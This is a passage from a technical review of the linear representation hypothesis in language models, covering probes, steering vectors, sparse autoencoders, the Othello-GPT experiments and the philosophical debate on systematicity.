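where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The hidden state is then a linear mixture, to which each possible value of each variable contributes one column of A, multiplied by the logarithm of that value's probability.

Language, for example, can be a variable with two values, whose columns are f for French and e for English. If a change in the text raises the probability of French from 0.1 to 0.9, the logarithm for French rises by 2.2 and the logarithm for English falls by 2.2. The hidden state moves by 2.2 × (f − e), which is a direction for language. Other changes can move the state along a different line in the plane of f and e. Raising the probability of French from 0.5 to 0.9 does this, because it changes the logarithms by 0.59 and −1.61. All the changes lie on one line only if one column is a multiple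 of the other. The theorem therefore gives a somewhat looser structure than one direction per concept.

It also rests on three conditions. There must be enough different tokens for the differences between their output vectors to span the whole space, which is easy to grant. The variables that a token points to must not differ too much from token to token. The context must almost completely determine the variables. This last condition is strong, because ordinary contexts leave a great deal open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" doesn't determine whether the next word will be "king" or "queen".

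That example comes from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, whose account allows for variables that the context leaves open. They describe two ways training could make differences between word pairs parallel, one of which depends on the statistics of the text. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man". The logarithms of these odds are the dot products of the hidden state h with u(queen) − u(king) and with u(woman) − u(man). If the two products are equal for all those hidden states, the two difference vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to all of those states. The assumption of equal odds holds if gender is independent of everything else, which it isn't in real text, and Jiang and colleagues grant that the assumption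 may be too restrictive.

Their other explanation depends on how training works. When the context does settle the gender, the wrong word should have a probability near zero, so training keeps pushing the odds further apart. In a simplified case with fixed hidden states, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, turns each pair's difference vector towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends on the contexts and not on the pair, so "king" and "queen" end up parallel to "man" and "woman". Directions also emerged when they trained models on artificial data with randomly generated dependencies between the concepts. Since the argument doesn't rely on anything specific to transformers, it should apply to other designs that predict the next token in the same way.

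Both accounts are about the last layer. In 2022, Elhage and others gave an informal argument for earlier layers. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so if a concept lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. This makes directions useful throughout the network, but it doesn't prove that training finds them.

### Storing a concept and reading it

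The informal argument treats storing a concept along a direction and reading it with a linear formula as the same thing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that they differ. A model stores concepts linearly if its hidden state is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ tells how strongly concept i is present and aᵢ is the vector that represents it. Concept i can be read linearly if there is also a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ.

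Let the vector for "cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, so they are far from perpendicular. A text about a happy cat has the state (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" with its own vector gives 1.6 instead of 1, because the "happy" vector adds 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) avoids this because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with "happy", so it reads exactly 1 from the happy cat. The probe (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". Perfect reading requires only that each probe be perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts, so the concept vectors themselves can lie close together.

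Steering with a concept's vector has a different effect from steering with its probe. Steering with the cat vector raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happiness reading unchanged. Steering with the cat probe lowers the happiness reading by about 0.94, and the model may write about a miserable cat. Garg and colleagues prove that in high dimensions a concept's vector and its probe can be almost at right angles, while the vectors of different concepts all point in nearly the same direction. Such arrangements require long vectors. If all vectors and probes have length one and the readings are nearly exact, each probe coincides with its concept vector and different concepts are at right angles.

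If a state has two numbers, linear probes can read at most two concepts from it exactly. Superposition means storing more concepts than a state has numbers, and it works only because few concepts are present at once. For example, three vectors of length one can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If each vector is also used as the probe for its concept, it gives 1 when only that concept is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A single concept is therefore easy to identify, but if all three are present, the vectors add up to zero, which is the same state as when none are present.

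The number of concepts that fit in a representation depends on how the model reads them. Suppose there are m possible concepts and at most k of them are present in any one text. If the reading can be complicated and non-linear, results from 2006 on signal compression show that a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough. If the reading must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² × log m dimensions are enough, and that the minimum is smaller by at most a factor of roughly log k. Adding a threshold and a simple non-linear function to each probe hardly changes the result.

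To show that this many dimensions are enough, they draw concept vectors at random and use each one as its own probe. In high dimensions any two such vectors are almost at right angles, so k concepts present together cause only a small error. For a million concepts with ten present at a time, the formula in their proof gives about 26,000 dimensions for a 99% chance that the random draw keeps every reading's error below 0.5. Raising the total to a million million concepts increases this only to about 48,000, while keeping a million concepts but having twenty present at a time increases it to about 103,000. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows much more slowly with the total number of concepts than with the number present at once. These figures are worst-case guarantees, so they don't imply that a state of 4,096 numbers is too small in practice. The result shows that linear reading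 can in principle handle very large numbers of concepts, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model stores a particular concept that way.

### The Othello board

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over enclosed discs of the other colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on lists of moves, with no description of the board, to predict which moves are legal. Non-linear probes still recovered the positions of the discs from its hidden states, while linear probes did poorly, which looked like clear evidence of a non-linear representation.

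Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network, which has eight layers and 512 numbers per hidden state. Their probes classified each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent or empty, instead of as black, white or empty.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy in any layer | Highest accuracy in any layer |
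|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black or white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the linear probe for colours was at first hardly better than this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

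The change matters so much because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and a disc's colour is a product. Let +1 stand for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let +1 also stand for black to move and −1 for white to move. The disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. A linear probe therefore cannot compute the colour from these two facts, even if the model represents both perfectly, but a non-linear probe can. Ownership is the more useful fact for the model, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours".

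Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states to flip a disc, and compared the model's moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc with the vector for "empty", errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The board representation doesn't account for everything the model does, though. From about the middle of the game, the model often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty.

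The result supports the hypothesis, but the same hidden states were non-linear for one description of the board and linear for another. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. If researchers can redescribe a concept until a linear probe succeeds, it is hard to tell when the hypothesis has failed. The steering results, and the fact that "mine" and "yours" suit the rules of Othello, are reasons to think that the new description was more than a convenient relabelling.

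### Relations that depend on frequency

A relation such as "the capital of" connects many pairs of things, so a single added vector may not capture it. Researchers instead look for a matrix W and a vector b that turn the hidden state of any subject into that of its object:

h(Paris) ≈ W h(France) + b

The formula works for some relations and not for others. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which country and capital fitted it well but company and chief executive did not, although the models had learned both relations well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo and others found that relations fitted the formula only when their subjects and objects often occurred together in the training text. This link held at every stage of training, which makes it unlikely that linear relations are simply a sign of a more capable model.

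The finding is a correlation, and frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways. But it is evidence against the idea that a model represents everything it has learned in the same linear form. A researcher who tests the hypothesis on capitals and genders is using cases where it is likely to hold.

### Almost everything is nearly at right angles

When Park and colleagues computed their inner product for every pair of the 27 concepts, most results were close to zero, and they took this as evidence that the product respects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and others, objects that the same would happen with almost any vectors. The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a typical deviation of 1/√n. A Llama state has 4,096 dimensions, so the deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The causal inner product makes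 near-zero results even more likely, because dividing by the covariance spreads the output vectors of the vocabulary as far apart as possible.

Golechha and others checked this with the code from a later paper, in which Park and others extended the method to hierarchies such as animals and mammals. Golechha's group used the same model, Google's Gemma 2B, but changed the concepts. The directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated objects gave the same pattern as animals did. Real categories also gave this pattern when the researchers replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, so the pattern cannot be evidence of what the model learned.

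The objection is sound about right angles, but it doesn't undermine other findings. Random vectors are rarely aligned, which makes the alignment of "king" and "queen" with "man" and "woman" more remarkable. Real output vectors aren't random, so the alignment should be compared with that of other word pairs from the same model, as Park and colleagues did. The steering results also don't depend on most concepts being at right angles by chance. The significance of the concept pairs that were not at right angles remains unclear. For example, the directions for different verb forms overlapped. Where two lists contain the same base verbs, some overlap is automatic, because both directions subtract the same vectors. This less easily explains why capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, the one pair with similar rules for capital letters.

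Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, see some merit on both sides. Because Park and colleagues named their inner product, the disputed question can be stated exactly: which inner product justifies calling two concepts perpendicular?

### What would count as a test

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis, as most papers use it, cannot be proved wrong. If a concept turns out to have no direction, a defender of the weak form can say that it wasn't one of the concepts meant. Success in one case also doesn't carry over to others. Even results on the analogies that made the idea famous depended on the test set. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. Evidence about the concepts in one model also goes out of date as new models replace it.

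Their remedy is to fix four things before testing: the model, the layer or other location, the concept and the dataset. The concept must come with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. Then the model represents the concept linearly at that place if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

average error of (Wh + b) over the dataset ≤ ε

Whether the model also uses the information remains a separate claim, which needs an intervention.

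The Othello results are no longer puzzling when the claims are stated this way. For this network, its seventh set of probed hidden states, games like those in the test set and a tolerance of 1% errors, the claim about "mine" and "yours" passes with 0.4% errors, and the claim about "black" and "white" fails with 25.2%. Neither result affects whether the other claim is true. But claims this narrow don't explain why some combinations of model, layer, concept and dataset work and others do not, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. They also rule out citing the hypothesis in general to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, as many papers do, when the cited evidence comes from other concepts at other layers.

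Yao and colleagues go further and argue that one name covers several hypotheses. In the first, a concept is a displacement, a fixed shift from one hidden state to another. In the second, it is something that can be read with a linear formula. In the third, hidden states are sums of concept vectors, as in superposition. In the fourth, a concept occupies a flat subspace of one or more dimensions. The circle of weekdays is a counterexample if each concept must be a single direction, but it is compatible with the subspace hypothesis because a circle lies in a plane.

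These hypotheses also differ mathematically. When a change of coordinates multiplies every hidden state by a matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose to give the same readings. This is why doubling one number in the output vectors above meant halving it in the hidden states. A probe and a steering vector are lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare them by their cosine or use one in place of the other. According to Yao and colleagues, this is legitimate only relative to a stated inner product. Their example is a well-known study of how chatbots refuse requests, which used one difference of means in two ways. Adding the vector at its full length made models refuse, and deleting its direction, for which length is irrelevant, stopped them refusing. These interventions test different claims, and more is needed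 to conclude that a single direction controls refusal.

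## Whether a concept's direction can be pinned down

Two research groups that look for the direction of politeness in the same layer of the same model can easily find different vectors if they use different methods, example sentences or random starting points for training. Since a concept has to be identifiable, this disagreement needs an explanation. It may be harmless if the vectors serve different purposes, or it may mean that there is no single direction to find.

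### Why methods give different vectors

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. French text raises the first by 2 on average and doesn't affect the second. Sentence length, which is unrelated to French, raises or lowers both together. The difference of means between French and other states is (2, 0), which is the shift that French produces. A probe for French finds a different direction, which subtracts some of the second number from the first. Because the second number varies with sentence length but not with French, this removes much of the unwanted variation.

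Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to compute a probe, does this with the formula

w = S⁻¹ × (average French state − average other state)

where S is the covariance matrix of the states within each group. If each number has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, w is proportional to (5, −4), whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.78. Along the difference of means, the two groups are 0.89 standard deviations apart. Along the probe they are 1.49 apart, so the probe is better at detecting French. But as with the probe for "cat", steering with it has a side effect: it also lowers the second number.

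*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern, a distinction that Stefan Haufe and others introduced in brain imaging in 2014. The two point the same way if the unwanted variation is equally large in every direction. Otherwise, the vector for detecting politeness will probably differ from the vector for producing it.

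Probes also depend heavily on their training examples. With 4,096 numbers per state and a few hundred examples, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, then has no best set of weights. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. This direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, so a few unusual sentences can change it.

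A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it (roughly the filter) and one that it adds to the reconstruction (roughly the pattern). But researchers have to search the dictionary for the feature that best fits politeness, and there may not be a good match. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common problems. A concept may split across several features, or a specialised feature may take over some of the cases of a broader one. *MAxBench* (2026) therefore sorts methods by whether they return a single direction, a flat subspace or a collection of directions.

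### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from published labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept's training set had 72 passages that expressed it and 72 that did not. The detection test used new passages, including difficult ones that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

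For the steering test, the researchers added each method's vector while the model answered everyday instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them, such as a fluent answer that ignores the concept or gibberish about it, scores zero overall. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

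| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 | not applicable |

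The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well, as one would expect from a filter. Detection is a poor guide to steering in the two autoencoder rows too, where using labelled passages to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The high detection scores are also not strong evidence about internal concepts, since counting words achieves 0.914. Word counts may score this high partly because one language model wrote the passages with the concept and another wrote most of those without it, so any difference in style helps to tell them apart.

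Difference of means, the average shift between two groups of states, beat sparse autoencoders on both tests, but its steering score was higher for only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1's steering score was more than twice as high as that of difference of means. The average shift contains no information about how later layers respond to it.

### The reply on behalf of sparse autoencoders

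Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it used poorly chosen and poorly labelled features. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag. They required at least 50 posts per tag, removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

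With these features, Gemma 2 9B's steering scores on several forums came close to those AxBench had reported for LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small number of extra parameters. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on that model, and sparse autoencoders less than 0.2. Prompting still scored higher. Surprisingly, filtering features for their influence on the output made only a modest difference. Features that the researchers chose only for what they respond to also tended to produce the matching topic, which is evidence that the same feature can both detect a topic and steer the model toward it.

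The study used other layers and sparser dictionaries, and it fixed a feature's coefficient instead of adding its vector. Sparsity mattered little, and Wu and colleagues had found that fixing coefficients worked worse on average than adding vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen present their tuning of the strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose it for each concept. Selecting features seems to have helped, because the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old labels. The concepts were probably easier too, because prompting also scored higher with the forum tags than with the old labels. For example, "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a description of several kinds of programming error.

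The comparison with simple baselines is less secure, since the study took the baseline scores from AxBench and did not run the difference of means on its own concepts. It also began with features that had good matches, so its results show that some features give effective control over a topic, but not that a dictionary contains such a feature for any concept a researcher chooses. In a test reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the goal was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A difference of means scored 84.5 when computed from hidden states and 42.3 when computed from sparse autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the autoencoder.

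### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers well may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For a small steering vector v, they approximate the model's output scores by

new scores ≈ old scores + α × Jv

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output score changes when each number in the hidden state changes a little. If n is a silent direction, for which Jn = 0, then v + n changes the scores exactly as v does. For example, suppose that the output depends only on the sum of two numbers in the state. The vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) all raise the sum by 2. The first two are at right angles, and nothing in the output favours one of them as the direction for politeness.

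The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait, and that at least some changes to the hidden state affect the output. It also requires a silent direction, which these assumptions don't guarantee. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and more than 100,000 output scores, every direction could affect the output. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that is silent for one prompt may affect the output for another. But Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect for all prompts and strengths. Their proof does not extend to strong steering, where the linear approximation fails.

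They tested the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they took the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and added random vectors at right angles to it. Classifiers then rated how strongly the outputs showed the trait. On average, the additions changed the ratings by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally use as the threshold for a non-negligible effect. In another test they replaced the difference of means with the direction along which the states varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the ratings differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

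These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the differences between two steered runs would also be small if neither vector had much effect. The random vectors had length one, which may be negligible next to an unscaled difference of means. When the researchers used additions as long as the steering vector and measured the output scores directly, the equivalence largely disappeared. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by 43.7, and the supposedly harmless addition moved them by another 40.9.

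Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further, by 57.8. But two shifts of 43.7 and 40.9 at right angles end up 59.9 apart, so this result doesn't require any silent directions. To estimate how many directions are silent, they looked for directions in which the hidden states for 200 prompts hardly varied. But with one state per prompt, 200 states can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the 4,096 would look unused whatever the later layers did. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that these are the directions the output ignores.

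The logical point holds despite these objections. If the only evidence that a vector represents politeness is that it makes the output more polite, other vectors may have equal support. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works and suggest that further constraints, such as sparsity or independence between concepts, might single out one vector.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives better evidence that different vectors can perform alike. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with vectors from one kind tended to be easy to steer with vectors from the others. The effects on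 individual questions agreed much less, and for some kinds of prompts they tended to be opposite, so vectors with the same average effect are not always interchangeable.

### A successful edit through an unused route

Activation patching along a direction can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Aleksandar Makelov and others. A state with two numbers can illustrate it. The first number is 1 for river sentences and −1 for money sentences, but no later layer uses it. The second number strongly affects the output, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The model distinguishes river sentences from money sentences in some other way.

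A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The river state (1, 0) has a reading of 0.71 along it, and the money state (−1, 0) has a reading of −0.71. To give the money state the river reading, the researcher adds 1.42 times the direction, which produces approximately (0, 1). The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The edit succeeds and the direction correlates with the concept, but the edit works through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. To rule this out, researchers need to check whether the edited state resembles states that ordinary text produces, and whether both parts of the direction affect the output when no edit is made.

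### Why some behaviours resist steering

Steering vectors can also push a model away from the behaviour they are meant to encourage. Braun tested steering on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of questions, each set about one behaviour or personality trait. Every question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. On average, steering raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other, but on about a third of questions it had the opposite effect. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

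Too little data is not the main reason steering works badly. For most behaviours, 150 pairs of examples were enough to give a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs. This vector is the average of the differences within the pairs. It was well determined even where steering worked badly, but it could be a poor summary of the individual pairs. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but most of each cancels out when they are averaged. Their average is (1, 0), each has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, and adding it reproduces neither difference.

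Braun found that the mean of these cosines predicted both how strongly a behaviour responded to steering and how often steering backfired. The distance between the two groups of states along the steering vector, in standard deviations, was also a good predictor. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, which is the difference of their means. Linear discriminant analysis could still separate them, so the states did contain information about the behaviour, but mainly in other directions. Braun concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for such behaviours. Some researchers have tried steering along curves instead.

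Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

(length of the difference of means)² / (total variance of the first group + total variance of the second group)

In the French example the ratio is 4 / (10 + 10) = 0.2. Across all models, datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which is how much the preference for the desired answer rises per unit of steering strength. Some of this correlation may be automatic, because a longer steering vector increases the ratio and, unless researchers rescale the vector, also has a stronger effect per unit of steering strength. But the mean cosine, which ignores the vector's length, correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

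To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial states from a known concept direction and a random selection of others. The ratio had a 0.91 correlation with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of other concepts present, and hardly at all with how much the concept directions overlapped. This suggests that steering fails when the difference of means misses the right direction. But the artificial states had a right direction by design, so the experiment can't show that every behaviour in a real model has one.

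A high score on these measures doesn't guarantee reliable steering. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, the differences agreed much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. One possible reason is that the differences then shared the instruction as well as the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) likewise found that all seven kinds of prompts often produced the opposite of the desired effect.

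### Repeating the training of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers can train it again with another random seed and see which features recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. All of them received the same data in the same order, so only the starting numbers differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

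By this standard, 52.2% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. Another 9.8% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Deleting the stable features from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to spelling and formatting. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

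The shares of stable and unstable features also depend on the autoencoder's design and training, not only on the model's concepts. The version above allowed exactly 64 active features per state and reproduced 89.2% of the variation in the states. An older design with about as many active features had 0.3% unstable features and 81.0% stable ones, but it reproduced only 83.3% of the variation. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

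As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, they found almost no stable features. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a plausible label is weaker evidence of something learned than recurrence is. But recurrence doesn't show that a label is correct, because researchers can misdescribe the same direction in both runs.

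The unstable features seldom recurred individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace from run to run, so they were not simply noise. This can happen when the vectors for several concepts lie in one plane. An autoencoder can describe points in that plane with many different sets of vectors, and the random start influences which set it learns. In a test on artificial data, 80 concepts had vectors in general positions and 20 had vectors in a shared plane. The autoencoder recovered the 80 in almost every run and the 20 in about a quarter of runs.

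In GPT-2 the shared region was much larger than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied about 60% of the dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The finding therefore shows that different runs divide the same region differently, but it doesn't identify a small subspace for any particular concept.

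### Whether the stable unit is a direction or a subspace

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest argument that individual directions are real. Suppose that every representation is a sum of at most K vectors from a fixed dictionary, and that texts provide a rich variety of combinations. The paper proves that no other dictionary of the same size can then describe every representation exactly with at most K vectors. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K vectors for some texts. The paper compares using a different dictionary to seeing a tree by a sidewalk every day and inventing the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort until you have to describe a tree on its own.

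The theory also predicts that small dictionaries contain the most common concepts, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Pairs of dictionaries from different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which looks for directions of greatest variation, most pairs shared no directions and none shared more than 15%. Both models specialise in representing texts, so the figures may differ for a chatbot's hidden states.

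This theorem is compatible with the argument that steering vectors are not identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider only what can be learned from the output, whereas Peng and colleagues use the representations themselves and assume that few concepts are present at once. The theorem also requires that no concept vector be a combination of a few others. Three vectors in a plane don't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to the artificial concepts that failed to recur in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment.

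The stable unit is thus a direction for some concepts and a subspace for others. A common concept that varies independently of others can have a direction that recurs across seeds, dictionary sizes and collections of text. In GPT-2, about half of the features recurred across seeds. Concepts that share a few dimensions, such as the days of the week, may have only a stable subspace, within which the choice of axes is arbitrary. For behaviours whose examples point in many directions, researchers have so far shown neither a stable direction nor a stable subspace. They can calculate the average difference precisely, but the resulting vector pushes up to half of the answers the wrong way.

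## Composing concepts: sums, roles and fillers

A model with reliable directions for dogs, men and biting must also represent who bit whom. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" involve the same concepts but describe different events. Philosophers were arguing about whether neural networks could handle such differences long before language models existed.

### The challenge from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong theory of the human mind. They defended the classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which have parts in the way sentences have words. Connectionists held that thinking consists of activity passing between simple connected units. Both sides accepted that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have parts.

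Fodor and Pylyshyn begin their argument with a property of language they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They point out that linguistic ability could have lacked this property. Unlike any native speaker, a traveller who has memorised a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

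The next premise is that thought is systematic too. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then people who understand both sentences can think both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should generally be able to learn to choose the picture with the triangle larger than the square. They call this an empirical question, but they are prepared to bet that animals are systematic in this way.

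Symbols with parts would explain systematicity. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of representations of John, of loving and of the girl, then a mind that can form it already has all the parts of the thought that the girl loves John. Each part must also mean roughly the same in both thoughts, or the shared parts wouldn't explain why the thoughts concern the same people and the same relation. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that networks offer no such explanation, because a network can have a unit for one of these thoughts without having a unit for the other.

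They accept that someone could wire a network to carry out operations on symbols. But then the symbols would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: a network theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing them.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford replied that the argument wrongly assumes that networks lack structured representations, since researchers had made many attempts to build them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as answers to the challenge and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed.

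The challenge also applies to language models, though training complicates it. Fodor and Pylyshyn want systematicity to follow from the design of the mind. A language model's training text contains many examples of the same words in different positions, so the model may learn to handle both orders even though its design doesn't guarantee that it will. That would explain why this particular model is systematic, but not why every mind has to be. Researchers can still ask whether a trained network represents both thoughts with the same parts.

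### Adding vectors

If concepts are directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims, the obvious way to combine them is to add their vectors. Adding the vectors for "happy" and "cat", for example, represents a happy cat well enough. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test how well this works in general. They split each word into its root and suffixes, so that "weightiness" is "weigh" plus "t" plus "y" plus "ness", and fit a vector to each part so that the sums are as close as possible to the embeddings of the whole words. Then they leave one word out, fit the vectors on the rest, add the vectors for the missing word's parts and check whether the nearest real embedding is the right one.

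They treated sentences the same way, using labels for the concepts each one mentions. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark is labelled with location, theatre name and genre. The labels correlated with the sentence embeddings much more strongly than shuffled labels did. The additive pattern grew stronger during training and in deeper layers, but weakened at the top layer.

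Guo and colleagues also list expressions for which addition should fail. A hot dog isn't a dog that is hot, "give up" has little to do with giving, and "Great job, you broke it again" is not praise. Addition also fails to capture word order, but their sentence labels can't reveal this because they record only which concepts are present. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" are (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 1). Both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then sum to (6, 5). The two sentences would have equal sums whatever the vectors were, because the order of addition never affects a sum. A transformer has other ways to register order, including position embeddings and attention, so the example counts only against addition as a theory of its hidden states.

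The best-known evidence for addition comes from word analogies. If "king" is royal + male, "man" is person + male and "woman" is person + female, then

king − man + woman = royal + female

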